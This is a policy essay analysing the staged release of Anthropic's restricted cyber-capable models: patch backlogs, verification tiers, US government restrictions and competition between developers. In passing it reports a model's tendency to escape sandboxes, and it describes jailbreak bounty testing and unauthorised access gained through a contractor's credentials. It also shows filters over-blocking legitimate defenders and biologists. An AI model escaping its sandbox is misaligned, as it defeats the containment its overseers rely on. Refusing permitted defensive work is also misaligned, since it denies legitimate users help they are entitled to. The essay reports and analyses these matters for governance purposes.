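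In October Anthropic raised its count of verified flaws found between April and July to at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check the figure because companies and governments seldom publish the flaws in their own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that testing of Mythos had exposed flaws in government systems, but no public list will show whether anyone has repaired them. The 129,000 flaws have been found but not necessarily fixed, and defenders are safer only once they fix them.

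The record is much clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The model first produces a list of unchecked possible flaws, called candidates. Outside security firms then try to reproduce them and write reports for the people who maintain the code, often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, and details normally stay private for up to 90 days so that users can update.

Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects as of 22 May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the number patched by then at 97. Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November.

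| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. The number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

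That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will turn out not to be flaws. The estimate also misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Anthropic's own figure for repair time, however, is probably too low. In May it said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. Unless the average allows for the other 455, it covers only the flaws that were quick to repair.

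Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. In September he counted 202 repaired flaws, when Anthropic's headline total was 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November he had counted 217, against a headline total of 629 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap, but Garrity couldn't reconcile the numbers.

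The repair rate also depends on the denominator. Poireault puts the 217 repairs at less than 0.5 per cent of everything found. The correct figure is nearly 0.6 per cent, which is a harsh measure because nobody has reviewed most of the candidates. The repairs are about 4 per cent of the 5,276 entries left in the ledger after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. Maintainers do not appear to be keeping up by any of these measures.

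Maintainers also receive reports of uneven quality. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that highly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. One project isn't a representative sample, but each of those reports took up a maintainer's time.

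Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic says this was faster because these customers could change their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. So being able to fix a flaw seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model that finds it.

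At three patches a day, keeping a model from the public for another month would allow time for about 100 open-source repairs, while a large company with its own engineers might fix that many flaws in a single release. Paying for more reviewers and maintainers would probably help open-source software more than a longer delay. Anthropic has moved in this direction. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in usage credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, and in October the company launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. But the credits pay for more use of Claude, and the shortage is of people to check its findings. Garrity complains that the checking is shifting onto the maintainers Glasswing was meant to help.

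The available evidence is not enough to determine how many attacks the programme has prevented. The Hacker News reported Garrity's finding that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Perhaps defenders fixed the rest in time, or perhaps attackers never had much use for them.

### Was Mythos Preview really so far ahead?

A narrow release gives defenders a head start only if the restricted model can do something that freely available ones can't. In its May update, Anthropic cited several outside testers who thought Mythos Preview could do this. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, called it a significant improvement over all existing models at exploiting flaws in websites. The model also came first on two new academic tests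 of exploit writing, whose development Anthropic had supported.

AISI's result deserves the most weight, since the institute doesn't sell a model. Mozilla's tenfold increase is less conclusive, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability supports the same conclusion.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move and says it isn't true that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that almost nobody had patched the flaws, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. These objections have held up better than his claim about Mythos, for which he gives no test results. Cheaper models may still be able to find many of the same flaws. Anthropic itself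 says that generally available models can find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated.

Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for dangerous ability. It planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out, and it later launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models. Outsiders also had very little evidence they could check early on. In April, VulnCheck found 75 entries mentioning Anthropic in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Of these, 40 credited its researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

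Anthropic has since made some of its claims easier to check. For each finding in the ledger, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text since publishing the hash. The code doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or even real, and it doesn't cover what the partners find in their own systems. A warning can be true even if it is also good marketing. The outside tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but Anthropic's largest totals still depend on its own account.

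### How long did the head start last?

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said at launch that the world should prepare for similar capabilities to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months (quoted in The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*). By June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast was too slow on one measure, the Chrome test, where GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in August, about four months after launch.

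By early September, according to Garrity, Anthropic had counted 421 patched flaws in open-source software. Defenders had fixed these, plus an unknown and probably much larger number in the partners' own products, before anyone could download a model that came close on that test. This is a real gain, but a small one compared with the tens of thousands of possible flaws still waiting for review.

Restricting access loses its value once attackers have an equivalent model, so a short head start can be a reason to start sooner and admit more defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had them or were about to get them at the time.

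However, every extra organisation is another place from which access can leak. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly by using an Anthropic contractor's credentials. The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and didn't attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the access reached beyond the contractor's environment.

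Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking its access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. A developer planning a narrow release should expect some unauthorised use and prepare to detect it.

A leaked account does far less damage than leaked weights, since the developer can close the account and check its logs. But the group that got into Mythos apparently did so on the first day, and could have attacked somebody before Anthropic found out. A developer therefore can't count on even a short period in which only the people it chose can use the model.

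### What a vetted trial can't test

As a trial, Glasswing showed Anthropic that the hard part of defensive work was checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Anthropic had already expected the model to find many of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By June, it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them.

The partners could tell Anthropic much less about the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen them because they were unlikely to attack anyone, and their version, Mythos 5, lacked the cyber filters. Anthropic therefore had to test those filters in other ways. It offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and nobody found one in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and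 Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

These results are encouraging, but a determined attacker has more time than a brief testing period allows. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps 30 days of traffic partly for that purpose. So the filters' main test came after the public launch. Anthropic began with strict filters and planned to loosen them as it learned which harmless requests they were blocking. This is also a kind of staged release, in which everyone gets the model at once and the developer later widens what it will do.

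A vetted group may be better at exposing faults in the model's own behaviour, because its members give the model long and difficult security tasks with few filters. One such fault is a tendency to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had measured fewer escapes in its newest model. These were controlled tests, which don't show whether the vetted users had helped to find the problem.

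### When filters stop the defenders

Strict filters make a model less useful to honest users. Anthropic said the filters were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who uses the model to write emails or ordinary software. At launch Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist might have triggered the filters all day.

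The same is true of security work. In October Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyber operations, and The Hacker News reported the results for Claude Opus 5.5. For users without special access, the filters blocked every task at the first request. For users approved for defensive work, they blocked 46. For users approved to carry out authorised attacks on their clients' systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

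The filters that blocked 46 of 50 tasks for approved defenders may have worked as Anthropic intended, if most of those tasks involve attacking a system. But defenders often need to show that an attack works before anyone will prioritise a repair. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may block people who are validating exploits or running authorised tests, and tells them to apply for verification. A hospital's security team that never applies, or is still waiting for an answer, has to work with a weaker tool, while an attacker can download GLM-5.3 without verification.

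Partial access, such as scanning code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, can reduce this drawback. It gives a company much of the defensive benefit without giving it much freedom to attack others, but it helps less when a defender needs to test a whole network.

### OpenAI's route to the same place

OpenAI had its own programme for vetted security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists an OpenAI post on trusted access dated 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, and a TechCrunch report from 30 April that OpenAI was restricting its Cyber model after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)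 described the two companies as converging on selective access.

OpenAI restricted access to the most dangerous functions of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly than access to the model itself. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, and said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two days later it began offering the model to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

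Limiting a release to a small group for a few days can reveal technical faults, but it gives defenders almost no time to repair anything. Any head start they get from Astra must therefore come from the continuing limit on its cyber functions. Anthropic reached a similar position more slowly. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day and relied on filters to separate them.

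OpenAI's approach lets ordinary users benefit sooner, but it depends on the filters working from the first day. Anthropic's nine weeks of complete restriction gave it some protection while its filters were unfinished. Nobody has shown which approach has prevented more harm, and the published scores don't help much. Anthropic lists 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench for Mythos 5.2 and 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

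### Is staging worth it for small improvements?

Sceptics of staged release have long argued that it adds little when a new model barely improves on what people can already use. They think a developer has little need for a narrow first stage if it already tests for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, guards against jailbreaks and monitors use. Under their argument, staging could still be useful when a model makes a large jump in a dangerous area, or when the developer does those other things badly.

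Mythos Preview warranted a staged release because it was well ahead of the trend and Anthropic said at the time that no company had adequate safeguards for such a model. The case for a delay was weaker with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. By then vetted users had already had two months with a similar model, so another waiting period would have gained them less.

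The later steps are harder to call small. Between Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic's score on CyScenarioBench rose from 61.7 to 76.3 per cent, and on CVE Rediscovery, another of its cyber tests, from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent. For deciding who gets access, it is more useful to compare a new model with what an attacker can get without passing any checks than with its predecessor. In late 2026, that means an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 or a public model with its filters on.

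Dangerous abilities also spread to a company's other models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September. By October, restricting Mythos 5.1 alone would therefore have achieved little, but Anthropic also restricted the same functions in its ordinary models.

Some sceptics have suggested a lighter kind of staging, in which the developer at first withholds fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). A developer can easily withhold fine-tuning on a hosted model. Scaffolding is harder to control because users can build their own around an ordinary API, although usage limits and monitoring of requests would catch some of it.

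A restriction also has to loosen as freely available models improve. If anyone can download a model that performs a certain cyber task well, a filter on that task mostly inconveniences defenders, though it may still stop an unskilled attacker who only knows how to use a chat page. Mythos 5.2 can probably still do things that no open-weight model can, and the vetted tier gives defenders a lead on those tasks. For tasks that GLM-5.3 already does well, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little by giving many more defenders access.

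## Who should count as a legitimate user, and who should decide?

A developer that wants to give many more defenders access first has to recognise them. A security team looking for holes in its own network and a gang looking for holes in somebody else's may send almost identical requests, so the developer can rarely tell them apart by wording alone. It has to check something about the person sending the request, and its choice of what to check determines who gets access. American companies largely made these decisions themselves until June 2026, when the US government began making some of them too.

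### What could entitle somebody to access?

Companies and governments have used at least seven grounds, usually several at once.

| Ground | Admits | Tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone who can prove who they are, including a criminal with a valid passport | People without accepted documents, and researchers who work under pseudonyms |
| Purpose | People with an approved use, and people who lie convincingly about theirs | Anyone whose honest work looks like an attack |
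| Competence | Certified testers and established laboratories | Beginners and the self-taught |
| Security | Organisations that can protect their accounts | Small hospitals, charities and town councils with weak IT |
| Nationality | Citizens of favoured countries, including their criminals | Defenders abroad, and foreign staff at domestic firms |
| Public benefit | Utilities, hospitals and maintainers of shared software | Ordinary businesses with smaller claims |
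| Ability to pay | Anyone with money | Volunteers and poorer universities |

Identity is the easiest thing to check. It is a poor guide to what somebody will do, but it becomes useful once something has gone wrong. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI in biology, borrows its approach from banking. Anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to establish who a customer is, known as "know your customer" or KYC, and then to watch the account. The bank needs monitoring to catch a customer who later turns to crime, and it needs the customer's identity to trace suspicious payments to a person. Under the proposal, research institutions would vouch for their scientists, whom they already vet through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. Monitoring would then cover the model's answers and each user's behaviour over time.

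Relying on institutions to approve users saves the developer from building its own vetting system, but it excludes scientists without an institution. An employer's approval may also be weaker evidence of legitimate use than it seems. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying a virus. People like this could well pass a check on their identity and employer, because both are real. A developer most needs to know a user's purpose, but in biology a single request can look harmless even when it is part of a dangerous project.

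Competence and security are imperfect criteria for access. A skilled security tester will do more good with a powerful model than a beginner, but could also do more damage. Organisations with the weakest security often most need help with it, so a developer that admits only users who can protect their accounts will turn away some of those it hoped to defend, such as hospitals. It could still help them indirectly by admitting a security firm that works for them.

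Ability to pay seems the least defensible ground for granting access, though every commercial service uses it. Prices for Anthropic's restricted models have fallen, with Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview in April. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, still expects payment to matter more. In *Cut Off*, he points out that copying a computer program costs its maker almost nothing, while every request to a frontier model uses scarce chips. A given level of ability gets cheaper each year, but he argues that the best available model keeps getting more expensive to use. A company that can't serve everyone who passes its checks will need another way to choose among them, and price is the obvious one.

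### How Anthropic checks an applicant

Anthropic combines most of these grounds in one scheme, which relaxes the cyber filters on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The middle tier is for red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to test it.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
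|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

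An individual needs a paid account, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. The only other requirement for the lowest tier is a promise to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replace access keys at least every seven days. Some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone.

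Anthropic asks for much more from a red team. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also show a recent piece of work or a client reference. Both kinds of firm must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic.

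Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have these controls, though its software enforces a few of them. For instance, a team's workspace on the developer platform stays inactive until its key settings meet the rules. A firm that exaggerates its background checks might still get through. The evidence about past work is probably the stronger safeguard because Anthropic can check it against public registers.

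In October, Anthropic published its reasons for turning organisations away. It may reject those whose main business falls outside defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers the legal environment they work in, including the risk that somebody could compel them to hand over access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible but broad enough to support almost any refusal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

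Approved users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their conversations by default and its staff may review any that automated systems flag. Many companies would hesitate to leave a record of their unfixed weaknesses with a supplier. Companies already exempt from retention can stay exempt for internal work. For others, Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which the customer stores the logs. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems will still scan recent traffic, but the warnings will go directly to the customer and need no review by Anthropic's employees. This should work well against a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password, but it offers much less protection if the customer's own management is behind the misuse.

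Biologists have waited longer for access than security teams. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that the public model's filters still made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was setting up a life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. In September, R&D World described the programme as open by invitation to selected American organisations. By late November, life scientists could apply themselves through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

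The two programmes are separate, so a security team with the highest cyber clearance is still subject to the ordinary biology filters. This makes sense because skill in testing bank networks is no reason to give a team help with viruses. In a similar arrangement, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, chosen partly on their biosafety and security controls. They must already have a service agreement with the company, so a university without one would have to become a customer before it could apply.

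Even a good check will reject many honest people, because dishonest applicants are probably rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people apply, ten of them intend harm, and a check catches nine of those ten but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else. The developer turns away about 500 honest applicants to stop nine dangerous ones, and the tenth still gets in. That might be justified for help with pathogens but not for help with reading malware. These wrongful rejections are a reason to keep the lowest tier easy to enter, as Anthropic has done, and to rely more on monitoring there.

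### What did the US government do in June 2026?

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he worried that the text could weaken America's lead over China. He signed a similar order on 2 June. Under that order, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), several agencies would develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

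The agencies would also design a voluntary framework for companies that make such models. A company could give the government access 30 days before public release, and share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure. The government wanted this time to find and repair weaknesses that the model might expose. It said it did not intend to create a licence, and the order gave it no power to stop a launch.

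A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Within days the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, which may be why the directive restricted users by citizenship rather than location. Anyone with a paid account could use Fable 5, and a company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can hardly exclude the foreign ones overnight, so Americans lost access too.

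Two announcements followed on 26 June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers approved by the administration, which had requested the limit. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. Hours later, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

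Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the same model with more safeguards. This was probably because of how each model reached its users, since officials can approve a short list of named organisations but not an unknown public. If the government had been ranking models by danger, it would have had more reason to allow Fable 5. The restrictions ended soon afterwards, and HLTH (2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic had restored access to both models.

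### Did the government have good grounds?

The administration was seriously worried about Mythos. Soon after Anthropic announced the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. A government that expects a new tool to reveal holes in its own networks has good reason to want access before the public gets it. Leicht also suggests a less public-spirited motive. An intelligence agency that keeps security flaws secret so it can use them in its own operations would like to know which ones a new model is about to reveal.

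David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon, though Sacks acknowledged "some truth to it". Anthropic's public warnings may well have led to the restrictions. But if companies learn that admitting a danger leads to a ban, the next company to find one may disclose less about it.

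Critics objected mainly to the evidence and the process. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his industry believed the action that led Anthropic to shut down Fable had any factual basis. He works for an AI security company, but he had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. His objection concerned Fable, the safeguarded public model, so it doesn't show that concern about Mythos was misplaced.

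Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, as AsiaOne reported. Her complaint would hold even if all 20 customers deserved access, because a hospital that wasn't among them had no published standard to meet and no obvious way to contest the decision.

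*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction on the day it was signed. But he was concerned that it was vague about which models would qualify and how the government would choose the "trusted partners" who got early access. Londoño thought that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with, and he named Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract.

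Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The timing fits Londoño's warning, but it doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic had just put a very capable model on public sale, and the government soon also asked for limits on a model from OpenAI, which had praised the order. The sequence does show that companies got little protection from the order being voluntary. The government had disclaimed a licensing system, but it could still use export controls to take a model off the market.

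OpenAI complied but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. It described the limit as a temporary step towards broader availability within weeks. It also said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and stayed below the company's own risk threshold, though it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks. In a brief public notice, Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption.

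### What remains of the government's role?

In late June the administration still hadn't fully developed the voluntary framework, and Crowell & Moring expected companies to face considerable uncertainty until the government had formal protocols. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within a month, where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the repair of software flaws. It directed federal agencies to help state and local governments obtain AI tools for defence. That provision deserves more attention than it received, because it would widen access for public bodies that might otherwise be the last to get these tools.

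The government's role is easier to see in the companies' own vetting. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and it sets no deadline because the reviews take so long. Members of Project Glasswing, the early-access group from April, moved into this tier without new approval for the models available at the time. Anthropic has said it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It also built the life sciences programme with the government.

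The emergency restrictions ended within weeks, but officials kept a say over the most sensitive access. Applicants are better off than in June in one respect, because Anthropic now publishes what they must submit, but they still can't tell which part of a decision comes from the company and which from the government. If Anthropic rejects a European bank's testing team, the bank may not know whether the reasons were technical or diplomatic.

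### Who is easily left out?

All three of Anthropic's cyber tiers are for people who use a model to secure other systems. None is described as a route for people who study the model itself, such as independent evaluators and AI safety researchers. An evaluator may need to turn the filters off to measure what the model can do, as the UK's AI Security Institute did, and then turn them back on to test whether users can bypass them. Monitoring is meant to catch attempts to bypass the filters, so an evaluator without an agreement risks losing their account partway through the work.

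The June order brought in government testers before the public, but Crowell & Moring's account of it describes no comparable role for independent testers. They have a strong public-benefit case for early access, because everyone else has to rely on the company's word until an outsider checks it. They also need few accounts. But their independence is at risk if the company chooses them, because it can favour friendly evaluators, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Public rules on who qualifies, with a right to publish the results, would reduce both problems.

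Small firms face different obstacles. A start-up founded eight months ago by one brilliant tester can't enter the red-team tier as a small firm, because it is too new and has too few certified staff. It may still get Defense Access. Reselling is harder, because Anthropic separately approves each service or product that a member offers to customers. In October it accepted applications only for services in which the member's own staff run the model. By early December it had also opened applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Many AI start-ups sell products that let customers write their own prompts, and Anthropic wasn't yet accepting those.

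The rule is cautious because a product that passes on customers' prompts could give unvetted people the same help as a vetted user. But it favours large security companies that can supply staff with the service. Leicht expects something similar across the economy, with clean access going to firms that could afford the lawyers and lobbyists to get on the list, while everyone else uses a chat window or another company's product. He thinks societies find out what AI is good for when ambitious small companies experiment with it, and that restricting these companies would slow growth. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests that vetting needn't be very burdensome at the lower levels, but high demand has already pushed its red-team reviews past their two weeks.

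Countries outside the United States have the least control over who gets access. Leicht wrote after the first Mythos announcement, when foreign governments found only American corporations on the list of partners. Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries in June, which answered part of his complaint. Ten days later, the directive on foreign nationals supported his larger point by showing that a defender in an allied country could have a contract, a good reputation and a working system, and still lose the model within a day because of a decision in Washington.

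Leicht gives three reasons to expect more of this. First, companies will restrict access to prevent misuse and distillation, in which rivals copy a model by training their own on its outputs. Second, computing power is scarce, so a foreign customer's money matters less than it did with ordinary software, and Congress or the White House might give American firms priority. Third, the Trump administration tends to bundle issues together, threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade, and Leicht expects some administration to use AI access in the same way.

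His main remedy is for an allied country to offer American companies cheap energy or good terms for building data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. If a company broke the promise, the country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive, idle data centre. If the US government forced the company to break it, the industry would lobby against the restriction to protect its investment.

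The plan would probably work better against a company than against the US government. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't bind the Commerce Department. Lobbying takes time, and the June restrictions took effect within days. Cutting the power would also hurt the host country's own users if they depended on the same data centre. The guarantee still seems worth having, because it would make a long exclusion more damaging to whoever imposed it, even if it couldn't prevent a short one. Leicht also wants these countries to keep some ability to build models themselves, and some governments see open-weight models as another way to avoid this dependence.

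A foreign government can also make its organisations easier to approve. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert a member's access or force the member to hand it over. Laws that protect companies from such demands, and better security in local data centres, would address concerns that AI developers have stated. Leicht's bargain would not help poorer countries, which have less to offer because they have few chips to host and little spare energy.

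### Would a fairer procedure help?

In 2024, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson called for model access to become its own field of governance, with decisions based on evidence about what different kinds of access let different groups do. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Kembery and Reed turned this idea into a policy companies could adopt. They found that developers were making access decisions ad hoc and opaquely, and proposed that each publish a Responsible Access Policy. The company would test what its model can do under each kind of access, assess the risks posed by different categories of user, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access.

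Anthropic's verification rules divide users into categories, match each category to permitted work and state what evidence an applicant needs. But Anthropic tells applicants that fitting a category doesn't guarantee approval, and it keeps wide discretion to refuse. Some discretion is necessary, because attackers could learn how to pass a fully predictable test. Even so, a company could keep its detection methods secret and still give a rejected hospital a specific reason and a review by someone who didn't make the original decision.

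Such a policy binds only the company that adopts it. It wouldn't have prevented the events of June, when the government overrode Anthropic's choices and asked OpenAI to accept the government's. That is an argument for putting the rules into law and having a regulator run the tiers. A hospital could then verify itself once for every developer. Smaller developers that can't afford a vetting department could rely on the regulator's list. Applicants could appeal to somebody who doesn't sell the model, and evaluators could receive access even if the company disliked their last report.

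The same change would give a government a permanent version of the power that worried Londoño. A regulator under political pressure could favour loyal companies or exclude the customers of disfavoured ones, and it could do so across the whole industry. It would also need to act quickly, since Anthropic aims to decide on a defender's access in two days and few public agencies could match that during an attack. A national regulator would have little reason to care about a clinic in another country, so allied governments would need to recognise one another's checks.

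It may be best for legislation to set the grounds for refusal and its limits, for companies or accredited firms to check applicants against them, and for an independent body to hear appeals. The government could keep emergency powers, but it would have to publish its reason, set an expiry date and restore access for verified defenders first. If these rules had applied in June, the government could still have paused Fable 5 while it investigated, but it would have had to explain the danger. A hospital left off OpenAI's list would have known what to submit and where to send it.

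## How does competition affect release decisions?

Competition affects how soon and how widely developers release their models. Until a law sets common rules for access, each developer sets its own while watching its rivals. If a company spends an extra month testing a model, a competitor may launch first, but launching early may show competitors how to catch up.

### Five links between competition and release

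The most familiar effect of competition is pressure to launch before a rival does. A new model is worth most to its developer while customers can't get anything better, so a delay matters more when that period is short. A month of extra testing uses up a twelfth of a company's lead if it expects to stay ahead for a year, but a quarter if it expects to stay ahead for four months.

A release also proves to rivals that something is possible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the example of Sputnik in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. President Eisenhower had put little weight on the speed of the American satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Afterwards he made it a priority, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit within four months, even though the Soviet Union hadn't shared its designs. Similarly,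 a company can learn from a rival's product that a line of research is worth funding, without learning how the product works.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, points out that releasing a model publicly lets rival developers use it to automate part of their AI research, which speeds up the whole field and shortens the leader's lead. Its author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Filters could block some use of the model for AI research, and Anthropic has begun trying to do this.

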